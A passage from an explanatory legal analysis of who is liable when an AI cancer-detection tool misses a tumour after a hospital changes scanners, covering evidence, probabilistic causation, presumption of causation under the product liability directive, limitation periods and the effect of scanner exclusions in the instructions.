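| Copy of the software version used | Developer | Whether the tool misses the tumour again when an expert reruns it |
| Test results for each scanner, and other hospitals' complaints | Developer | How much accuracy fell, and whether anyone could have known |
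| Instructions in force in September 2029 | Both | Whether they covered the new scanner |
| Radiologist's report | Hospital | Whether the radiologist relied on the tool |

The hospital could have deleted its log in March 2030, after the six-month minimum and a year before anyone discovered the error. But Article 26 also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, and six months would be hard to defend for a cancer tool. If the log is gone, an expert could instead rerun the original image on a copy of the software version used at the time.

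### What the patient must prove

To succeed against the developer, the patient must first show that the tool was defective. The specialist's reading of the 2029 image would probably make the claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. The tool's results for each scanner are the most important evidence, because even a good tool misses some tumours and one miss does not prove a defect.

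Suppose those results show that the tool catches 90 of 100 tumours on the old scanner and 60 of 100 on the new one. If the two sets of tumours were equally hard to find, and the tool would miss every tumour on the new scanner that it would miss on the old one, then 10 of the 40 misses on the new scanner would have happened on the old one too. The new scanner caused the other 30, so there is a 75% chance that it caused the tool to miss this patient's tumour.

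Preventing the patient's injury would also have required the radiologist to act on a correct alert and earlier treatment to help. If the chances of these were 80% and 70%, the chance that a correct alert would have prevented the injury would be 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 42%. A court that required the patient to show that causation was more likely than not might reject the claim.

Under the directive, once the patient has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Cancer that advances after a missed diagnosis fits that description well. The developer would then have to show that the radiologist would have ignored the alert or that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

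If the tool was defective, the developer owes the patient full compensation even if the hospital's carelessness contributed to the harm, though national law may let the developer recover a share from the hospital afterwards. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own 33% share of the compensatory damages.

The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is liable. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. These time limits suit silent failures much better than a six-month retention period for logs does.

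A claim against the hospital would fall under national law, and the patient would usually have to prove carelessness. The record of the scanner change would matter most. If it showed that staff replaced the scanner without checking whether the tool still worked, the patient would have a reasonable case.

### If the instructions had excluded the scanner

If the instructions had listed three tested scanners and told hospitals not to use the tool with any other, the hospital would have broken its duty to follow them, and the patient's case against the hospital would be much stronger. The developer could argue that a tool with a clear, prominent limit is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and the patient could no longer argue that the instructions failed to mention scanners.

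The exclusion would not automatically protect the developer. Courts must consider foreseeable use as well as instructions, and a hospital that buys a new scanner may well forget that the manual excludes it. If the software could read the scanner's name but still returned an ordinary "clear" result, the patient could argue that the design was defective. Tesla faced a similar argument for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads that its manual excluded. The patient's case would be stronger if the developer's records showed that several hospitals were using the tool with excluded scanners.

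If the software had refused the image, or shown a prominent warning that staff had to dismiss, the developer would have a good defence. Most of the responsibility would then lie with the hospital, especially if it had told radiologists to dismiss such warnings to save time. But a sentence disclaiming liability for other scanners would not protect the developer, because the directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.
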